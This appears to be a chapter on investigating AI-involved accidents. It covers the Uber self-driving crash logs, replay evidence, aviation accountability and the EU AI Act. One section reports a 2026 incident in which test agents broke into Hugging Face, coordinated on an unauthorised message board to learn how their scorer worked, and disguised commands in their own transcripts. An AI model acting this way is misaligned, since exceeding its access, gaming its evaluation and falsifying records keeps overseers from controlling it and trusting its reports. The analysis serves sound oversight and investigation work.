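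At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so, and it detected an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the supervisor, to allow time for it to verify the hazard or for the supervisor to take over. After that second, it was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision. It calculated that it would not, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The supervisor turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

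The log recorded the times, labels, predicted paths, speeds and planned actions, but someone who knew the software had to explain the rules behind them.

| What the log showed | What knowledge of the design added |
|---|---|
| The predicted path often returned to "stationary" when the label changed | The software discarded an object's previous positions |
| No emergency braking for a second after the software recognised the danger | Uber had added the delay because it worried about false alarms |
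| Only a gradual slowdown at the end | The software did not brake hard merely to reduce the force of a collision |
| The label was never "pedestrian" | The design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document, shows how closely the investigators worked with the companies. The group that produced it included an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a Volvo director, with no other members. Uber supplied a summary of the data and, at the investigators' request, played back the sensor recordings. The investigators used this playback to build their timeline.

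The investigators had some independent evidence, because the car was a modified Volvo and its factory-fitted modules had recorded several seconds around the impact. The NTSB compared the Volvo and Uber data on the car's motion and found them consistent. But Volvo's modules did not record how Uber's software had classified the woman, so the most important part of the timeline still came from Uber.

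The log also shows why a record of speed is not enough. The car slowed slightly in the last second and a half because it was preparing for a planned right turn at the next junction. From the speed alone, an investigator might think it was reacting to the woman. The recorded motion plan makes the reason clear, because the software generated it 3.6 seconds before the impact, when it still predicted that she would stay out of the car's way.

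A communication delay left it unclear whether the slowdown began before the supervisor took control. The timeline also doesn't show why the software treated a newly labelled bicycle as stationary 2.6 seconds before impact but predicted at 1.2 seconds that it would be in the car's path. The NTSB notes that path prediction depended on many factors not listed in the table. The labels don't show what in the sensor data led the software to classify a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle.

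The investigators could recommend changes without answering that last question, because much of the danger came from written rules about what to do with the labels. This would be harder for a system in which a single neural network turned camera images directly into steering and braking.

The report's detailed timeline points to different remedies from those suggested in an account written before it. *Explaining Explanations to Society* (Gilpin, Testart and colleagues, 2019) relied on a press report from May 2018 and attributed the crash to a false positive in the monitoring of the pedestrian. It therefore suggested that Uber might need to change the sensitivity of its error detection. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changed.

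Records of the supervisor mattered too. A camera inside the car showed that she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. The NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been paying attention. It could not have established this from the driving software's data alone.

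### What a replay can prove

To use a replay as evidence, investigators should first run the recorded inputs through an unaltered copy of the system and check that it produces the recorded outputs. If the system's outputs are partly random, they need many runs to see whether the recorded output falls within the normal range. They should change something only after this check. In the Uber case, they could keep the woman's previous positions when the label changed, leave everything else alone, and see how much earlier the software predicted that she would enter the car's lane.

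Uber reran the sensor data from the crash through its software from September 2018, six months after the crash. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said the new version would have recognised the pedestrian from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started braking more than four seconds before it. This is evidence that the new software could handle that situation, but it doesn't show which fault caused the crash, because Uber had made several changes at once. Uber also ran the test itself, and its engineers already knew about the crash.

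Volvo tested whether its factory-fitted emergency braking, which was off while Uber's software was driving, would have helped. It simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. But Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The result depends on these assumptions, as with the simulator flights after the Hudson landing, and Volvo had an interest in showing that its system worked.

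Both tests illustrate a difficulty with replaying a recording. The images show what the sensors detected as the original car drove towards the woman. If a copy of the software brakes four seconds before the impact, the later images no longer match what a braking car's sensors would have detected. Investigators can rely on the recording to show when the copy first acts differently. To find out what would have happened next, they need a simulation that calculates new sensor readings, which may be less realistic than the recording.

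### Reconstructing the conduct of 1,200 agents

Investigators may have almost complete records of what an AI system did and still struggle to read them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings.

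The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. The researchers received a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and chains of thought. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. At first, OpenAI provided only about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss agents that used the board without joining the attack. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set, and the researchers substantially revised their report.

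The records clarified the agents' purpose. Before the investigation, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* described the goal as stealing test solutions. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. With only a list of commands, an investigator would struggle to tell these two goals apart. Chains of thought can misrepresent an agent's reasons, but the agents also assigned tasks to one another in messages, which provided additional evidence.

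The researchers also tested how complete their records were. They took 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts were missing some of what those agents did. Crash investigators could use the same method, for example by checking whether each command in an AI's log also appears in the flight recorder's data.

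Individual actions had no time stamps, so the researchers had to estimate when each one happened. OpenAI had retrieved the exact times of 20 actions, and the researchers checked their method against those. Without a reliable order of events, investigators can't tell whether a message prompted an action or only reported it.

More unusually, some agents had tampered with their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had disguised as different commands. METR found only small and obvious tests of this technique and thought agents were unlikely to have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it, but it could not rule out better-hidden tampering. A recorder therefore has to be kept where the AI cannot alter it. It should also take data from the equipment that carries out a command, since even a secure recorder will store a false entry if the AI is its only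 source.

Most of the transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so the researchers gave much of the work to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart and invented differences between two datasets. The researchers checked what they could but had to accept much of the analysis, and they could not rule out that the agents had misled them. An aviation agency that used AI to search its logs would need people to check a sample of the original records, including parts where the AI had reported nothing of interest.

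The investigators had interviews and nearly complete transcripts, but they couldn't rerun the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. So the investigators couldn't remove one of an agent's stated reasons and see whether the agent still joined the attack. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

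### Explanations for the crew and for investigators

In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes operational explainability, for people who use a system in service, from development and post-operations explainability, for those who build it, approve it or investigate it afterwards. EASA also asks developers to provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour after a flight, including its interactions with the user.

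In November 2025, EASA published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation for public consultation, but the consultation doesn't by itself require manufacturers to record anything.

EASA groups investigators with developers, but investigators need a developer's level of detail written in terms a pilot could follow. If a recorder stores only what a developer would find useful, investigators will depend on the developer to explain it.

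One proposal would have the system write an explanation at the time of each action. *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical collision between a self-driving car and another car as both turn left at a junction without traffic lights. The self-driving car has stored its action, a justification for it and an estimate of the remaining risk, so investigators can look up why it turned. The researchers did not test whether such explanations would help.

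Nobody can adapt a stored explanation to fit the accident afterwards. But the explanation may not reflect how the system actually reached its output, so the recorder should also store the system's inputs and internal state. Investigators could then rerun the system to check the explanation, or use methods developed after the aircraft was built.

### Why the records may be missing or unreadable

The amount of data makes it hard to record every input. The exoskeleton's recorder was designed for 12 values per second, but Uber's car had 11 cameras, eight radars and a laser scanner. One uncompressed high-definition camera at 30 frames per second produces about 187 megabytes every second, so 11 would produce more than seven terabytes an hour. Compression greatly reduces this but removes detail, and a model sensitive to that detail may behave differently in a replay. A practical compromise would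 be to keep commands, labels and scores for the whole flight, and exact images only for the last several minutes. A fault that began earlier would then be hard to investigate.

Recording less would also protect people's privacy. The camera that showed where Uber's supervisor was looking had filmed her throughout the trip, and the draft standard for robots has fields for camera images and sound, which a care robot would record in somebody's home. Overwriting old records limits this intrusion but can destroy evidence. Restricting who may open a recording, and for what purpose, would protect people without losing the data.

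Developers change models quickly, and they often should after an accident. Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and used modified software when it resumed nine months later. Developers can repair the systems in service and still keep a sealed copy of the version involved in the accident. The recorder could store a digital fingerprint of that version, a short code calculated from all the model's weights, so that investigators can check that they have the right copy. If even one weight in the copy is different, its fingerprint will almost certainly not match.

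Trade secrets affect both what investigators see and what they may publish. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, and it allowed the researchers to quote no more than 30 extracts from the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase the rest. METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, but readers can't verify this. METR also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside researchers, and that this influenced some of the wording. An agency with the legal power to demand evidence would have less need to stay on good terms with the developer.

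Investigators may have every record and still be unable to decode them if only the manufacturer of the aircraft's AI has software that can open and display the files and run the model. Regulators could test for this before approving the system by giving an independent team the recording of a routine flight and asking them to reproduce one of the AI's decisions without the manufacturer's help.

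## Does accountability require that domain experts can understand the AI?

Even if investigators have every record and can reproduce the AI's decision to land on the wet runway, somebody still has to answer for the overrun. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to answer for an outcome and bear its consequences. An AI system cannot bear them because it has no licence or money to lose. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, also assumes that only humans can be responsible agents. That leaves the pilots, the airline, the aircraft manufacturer, the company that supplied the AI and the regulator that approved it.

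How well other people need to understand the AI depends on why they want an explanation. After a crash, they may want one for any of four reasons.

| Aim | Who asks | What the explanation has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from the accident | Safety investigators | What caused it, and what would prevent another |
| Assigning liability | Courts and insurers | Whether someone broke a duty or supplied a defective product, and whether that caused the harm |
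| Answering to victims | Injured people and bereaved families | What happened and why, from someone who accepts a duty to tell them |
| Deciding whether the AI stays in service | Regulators and airlines | Whether other aircraft have the same fault, and how often it would matter |

An explanation may serve some of these aims but not others. Investigators who find that the agent would have gone around if the flight had been on time can recommend removing punctuality from the rewards. A court would also need to know who included it and whether a careful developer would have foreseen the danger. A regulator would ask how many other late flights had nearly overrun the runway. If a passenger died, the family might want to hear from the people who let the agent weigh punctuality against safety.

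The aims also have different deadlines. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash, in March 2019, years before the final report on that accident. They could do this without fully understanding the fault, but they needed a much better explanation before letting the aircraft fly again.

### Why safety investigators do not assign blame

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for crash investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. The annex makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation and states, "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability" (quoted in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations*, 2022). Courts and disciplinary bodies can still apportion blame or liability, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires their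 proceedings to be separate from the investigation.

The separation encourages witnesses to talk freely, and it also keeps investigators from stopping once they have found someone to blame. Blay Whitby, an AI ethics specialist who wrote the BCS article on aviation safety, says that air accident investigators no longer use the term "pilot error", because they need to know why the pilot made that particular error. They have often found fatigue behind such errors, and strict rules now guarantee pilots rest between flights.

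If the manufacturer's AI was flying, its engineers would be the witnesses with something to fear. They may remember a meeting where the team chose a low penalty for runway overruns, or know that somebody cut short the tests on wet runways. They will say less if a prosecutor can use their statements. Investigators don't need to promise the AI anything, because fear of prosecution won't affect what it discloses.

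The manufacturer decides what the AI records. If any logged reason could become evidence in a damages case, the manufacturer has an incentive to log less, or to have the AI write reasons that would sound good in court. Keeping the logs confidential would weaken that incentive but would also deprive courts and families of evidence. It would be better to require the important records, so that a manufacturer can't protect itself by leaving them out.

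Annex 13 also gives manufacturers a way to take part in the investigation. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that the country where the accident happened normally runs the investigation. The countries of the aircraft's design and manufacture may each appoint a representative, who can bring advisers. ICAO defines these countries by the companies responsible for the aircraft's type design and final assembly. If a company elsewhere supplied only the AI, its country could not appoint a representative on this basis, even if the company's engineers knew more about the decision than anyone else. Investigators would have to seek the company's help another way.

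An investigation can be public without assigning blame. ICAO encourages the country running an investigation to publish a final report within 12 months. Whitby wants AI failures to be investigated in the same open, no-blame way. He rejects the objection that software is commercially confidential, because aircraft manufacturers also compete and still accept investigators analysing their products and publishing the results. He wants technical experts rather than lawyers to do this work.

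That would suit the first aim well, but a court could not treat the resulting report as a list of culprits, because investigators include anything that could help prevent another accident, even if nobody was at fault. For example, they might recommend a higher overrun penalty even though the original figure was reasonable given what the developers knew when they chose it.

### The argument from accountability

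The case for making AI intelligible to domain experts goes as follows:

1. A person or organisation must answer for what an AI system does.
2. To answer, they must give reasons that other people can test.
3. The people who test those reasons are domain experts.
4. Therefore, the reasons must be intelligible to domain experts.

The first premise can hold even when no one is guilty. An airline can owe families an account of an accident that it could not have prevented. It is harder to say who should answer for what. Coeckelbergh starts from the idea, which goes back to Aristotle, that people are responsible for an action if they controlled it and knew what they were doing. In the wet-runway landing, the pilots could have taken over but did not know that the agent gave points for punctuality. The developers knew this but were not in the cockpit. Coeckelbergh calls this familiar difficulty the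 problem of "many hands" and adds a problem of "many things", since several pieces of technology may also have contributed. Both problems make it harder to find the right people, but they don't remove the duty to answer.

The second premise is ambiguous, because "reasons" could mean the AI's reasons for landing or the company's reasons for putting the AI into service. Negligence law is mostly about the company. Route Fifty's *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* (2022) applies Donoghue v Stevenson, a case that began when a woman reported finding a decomposing snail in her ginger beer. The manufacturer was expected to bottle drinks safely, but not to predict what snails would do. By the same logic, an AI manufacturer could defend itself by showing how it had tested, audited and monitored its system, without explaining what the AI did in the last seconds before the crash.

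That might satisfy a court, but investigators would still need the AI's reasons, because a fault can get through good testing. The victims have a claim to those reasons too. Coeckelbergh argues for explainability partly on the grounds that people affected by a decision may demand reasons for it. Mitja Kara, writing for an AI ethics institute in Munich, argues that people cannot meaningfully contest an AI's output if nobody can tell them how it arose. A family that doubts the airline's account of a crash would be in a similar position.

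The third premise is only partly true. Judges decide on liability, and few of them are pilots or engineers. Machine-learning specialists are better qualified than pilots to check whether the delay changed the agent's output. But someone who knows aviation has to judge whether a delay is an acceptable reason to land. That person is also more likely to notice that the reasons leave out the standing water.

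The narrower conclusion is therefore that domain experts need claims about the AI's behaviour in terms of their own field, and some way to check these claims, such as predicting the result of a rerun, but don't have to follow the network's arithmetic.

Investigators can't read a pilot's brain. Whitby points out that they instead ask what information the pilot had, how the pilot was trained to respond to it, and how the pilot did respond. He expects these questions to work equally well on an artificial network. That seems optimistic for the question about training, because investigators know what a pilot's training covers, whereas an AI may have learned from millions of examples that no investigator has seen.

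### Can proven reliability replace an explanation?

One objection to the argument is that people often rely on things nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood, but they had good evidence that both drugs worked. Plausible explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they thought this would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong.

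On this view, regulators should test an AI thoroughly, approve it only for the tasks and conditions covered by the tests, and keep checking its record. Requiring an explanation could lead to more deaths. If an opaque agent overran the runway on one landing in 10 million and a readable one did so on one in 5 million, then over 30 million landings a year, choosing the readable agent would mean six overruns instead of three.

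The pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk of death can also be read as support for this objection. Its predictions were right for patients who received the usual treatment, and became dangerous only if a hospital used them to decide who needed that treatment. A rule restricting the model to the use it had been tested for would have prevented the harm without anyone having to explain the model. But someone would have had to realise that the two uses were different, and doctors could spot the problem because they could read the model.

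In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the charge that putting interpretability first in medicine is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one, and that this alone gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems. An accurate system helps nobody if doctors refuse to use it. This argument is stronger for an AI that advises pilots, who can ignore its advice, than for one that flies the aircraft itself.

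The comparison with medicines is also weaker in aviation. Doctors have to accept unexplained treatments because they often know little about what causes a disease. Engineers know a great deal about lift, braking and wet runways, so an aviation expert can check an AI's reasons against established physics.

Reliability is also hard to prove when failures are very rare. To be 95% confident that an agent overruns on fewer than one landing in 10 million, testers would need about 30 million landings without an overrun. They could run most of these in a simulator, but the result would depend on how realistically the simulator modelled a wet runway.

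A good safety record doesn't explain a crash. The crash may be the one failure in 10 million that everyone expected, or last month's software update may have introduced a new fault. Regulators might keep the system in service in the first case and should ground it in the second. They need at least some account of the cause to tell which it was.

The reliability objection is most convincing when a person still makes the decision. Blackman (2025) reviews both sides of the medical debate and finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Aviation regulators could likewise distinguish between an AI that flies the aircraft and one that advises the pilot. But they should not assume that the pilot will catch the AI's mistakes, because many professionals in the diversion study accepted the recommendation of Hanover.

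### Can specialists or strict liability fill the gap?

A second objection is that domain experts don't need to understand the AI if specialists can testify about it. Courts already hear from pathologists and metallurgists whose methods few judges could repeat, and investigation agencies could hire AI specialists in the same way.

Investigators will certainly have to rely on AI specialists, but specialists can disagree. An investigator who doesn't know to ask what each specialist compared the landing with could only choose the more persuasive witness. Specialists also need domain experts to tell them what to test. A specialist may report that the agent gave little weight to standing water without realising that a pilot would find this alarming.

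Specialists can make their testimony easier to check by making predictions. If they say that punctuality caused the landing, they can predict what the agent will do in 20 new situations chosen by the pilots on the team, then run the agent so the pilots can see for themselves whether the predictions were right.

Whether an explanation is good enough also depends on how experts use it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand how an opaque system functions and justify decisions based on its output. A doctor or pilot can reasonably defend a decision by pointing to what the system displayed at the time. But an approximate explanation is weak evidence about the AI itself, because it can be wrong about the cause. A court judging the pilot can therefore use an explanation that investigators should not rely on.

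The third objection comes from strict liability, under which someone has to pay for harm even if they were not at fault. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, for example, an airline is liable up to a set amount for a passenger's death on an international flight, even if it was not negligent. The family doesn't have to show why the aircraft crashed or why an AI landed it.

Strict liability makes the argument from accountability much weaker for compensation. Victims can receive money before specialists agree on the cause, and a company that pays for every accident has a reason to look for faults itself. But the airline will probably want to recover its costs from the manufacturer, and the manufacturer from the AI's supplier. If those claims depend on whose product was defective, the companies will still argue over the cause. The victim's family will also still want to know why their relative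 died, and the regulator will still need to know whether the same thing could happen again.

### When the nearest human takes the blame

If nobody can explain what the AI did, blame may fall on the person whose conduct is easiest to understand. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that here the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its reputation.

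Air France Flight 447 is one of her main examples. The Airbus was flying from Brazil to France in 2009 when ice blocked the sensors that measured its airspeed. Without those readings, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually. One of them raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled because its wings met the air at too steep an angle to keep it up. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

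The French investigators listed the pilots' actions, the crew's training and the aircraft's feedback to the crew among the causes. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. They gave less prominence to the fact that Airbus had already recognised a problem with these sensors and begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish argues that official rules encourage this kind of blame. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computers control. Under the certification standards, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. So if an accident results from a bad handover, the autopilot has not malfunctioned, and only the pilot is left to blame. Yet research has found that pilots become less alert and lose some of their skills when automation does most of the flying.

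The supervisor of Uber's test car was in a similar position. Elish quotes the local police chief, who said soon after the crash that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the supervisor. The NTSB's preliminary report, which described the software's failures, came out two months after the crash. Prosecutors later charged the supervisor but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She bore some blame because she had been looking away from the road, but she hadn't designed the software or decided to delay its emergency braking.

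Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could learn of a malfunction only from patients who felt pain. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced them to the manufacturer's software. Elish infers that operators are more likely to be blamed immediately after a highly publicised accident, and when the technology has performed as designed.

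A captain who followed an AI's advice to land on the wet runway would fit that description. The crash would be in the news within minutes, and the AI might have worked exactly as its developers intended. Reporters would understand at once that the captain had chosen to land, but investigators could take months to find out about the delay. The captain would also have had the legal authority to refuse the advice.

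To judge the captain fairly, investigators need to establish what the crew could have known and done, including whether the airline had told its pilots that the adviser took delays into account, how long the crew had to decide, and whether anything else in the cockpit contradicted the advice. If the crew had just heard a report of poor braking and landed anyway, they share responsibility. If the display showed only a recommendation and a green light, much more of the responsibility belongs to the people who designed and approved the display.

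Elish cites the accident investigator Jerome Lederer, who proposed in 1974 to replace "pilot error" with categories that included error induced by the aircraft's design. An error induced by an AI's advice would fit into such a scheme.

Explanations can make the pilot's position worse. If the adviser had displayed an overrun score of −6, the manufacturer could claim that it had warned the captain, even if no pilot could tell what −6 meant. A manufacturer should have to show that pilots in tests understood an explanation and could act on it in the time available before it uses that explanation to shift responsibility to the crew. Elish's article is mainly about public perceptions of blame in the United States, not legal liability, but she warns that these perceptions can influence official reports and the law.

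### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems used for purposes such as hiring or credit scoring. Four of the Act's articles are relevant to explanation. The last column describes what each would mean for the landing system if it applied directly.

| Article | What it requires | What it would mean for the landing |
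|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime | A log of relevant events, though not necessarily the score for going around |
| 13 | The organisation using the system can interpret its output, and receives instructions covering its accuracy, limits and known risks | The airline would learn about known problems on wet runways |
| 14 | The people overseeing the system can understand its limits, guard against overreliance, interpret its output, and override or stop it | The crew could recognise a bad landing decision and take over |
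| 86 | A person significantly affected by certain decisions can obtain a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Nothing, because it covers listed uses such as credit scoring |

None of these articles requires a system to be understandable to a crash investigator. Article 13 comes closest, but it is for the organisations that use the system, and an airline could meet its needs by employing specialists.

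Aviation also has its own safety law, so most of the Act's duties do not apply directly to aircraft systems. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* adds the same obligation to seven more articles of aviation law and leaves aviation's existing authorities and procedures in place. The obligation covers Articles 12, 13 and 14 of the Act, but not Article 86. Taking a requirement into account is weaker than applying it, so the effect on a landing system will depend on the rules the Commission adopts and how EASA puts them into practice.

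The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, this was done so that standards and support measures would be ready first. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to ECIJA's *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

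Neither date applies to an AI that lands airliners, because its duties will come from aviation rules. Those rules could go further than the Act and require a manufacturer to show, before approval, that investigators with no AI training can use the AI's records and explanations to find a planted fault.
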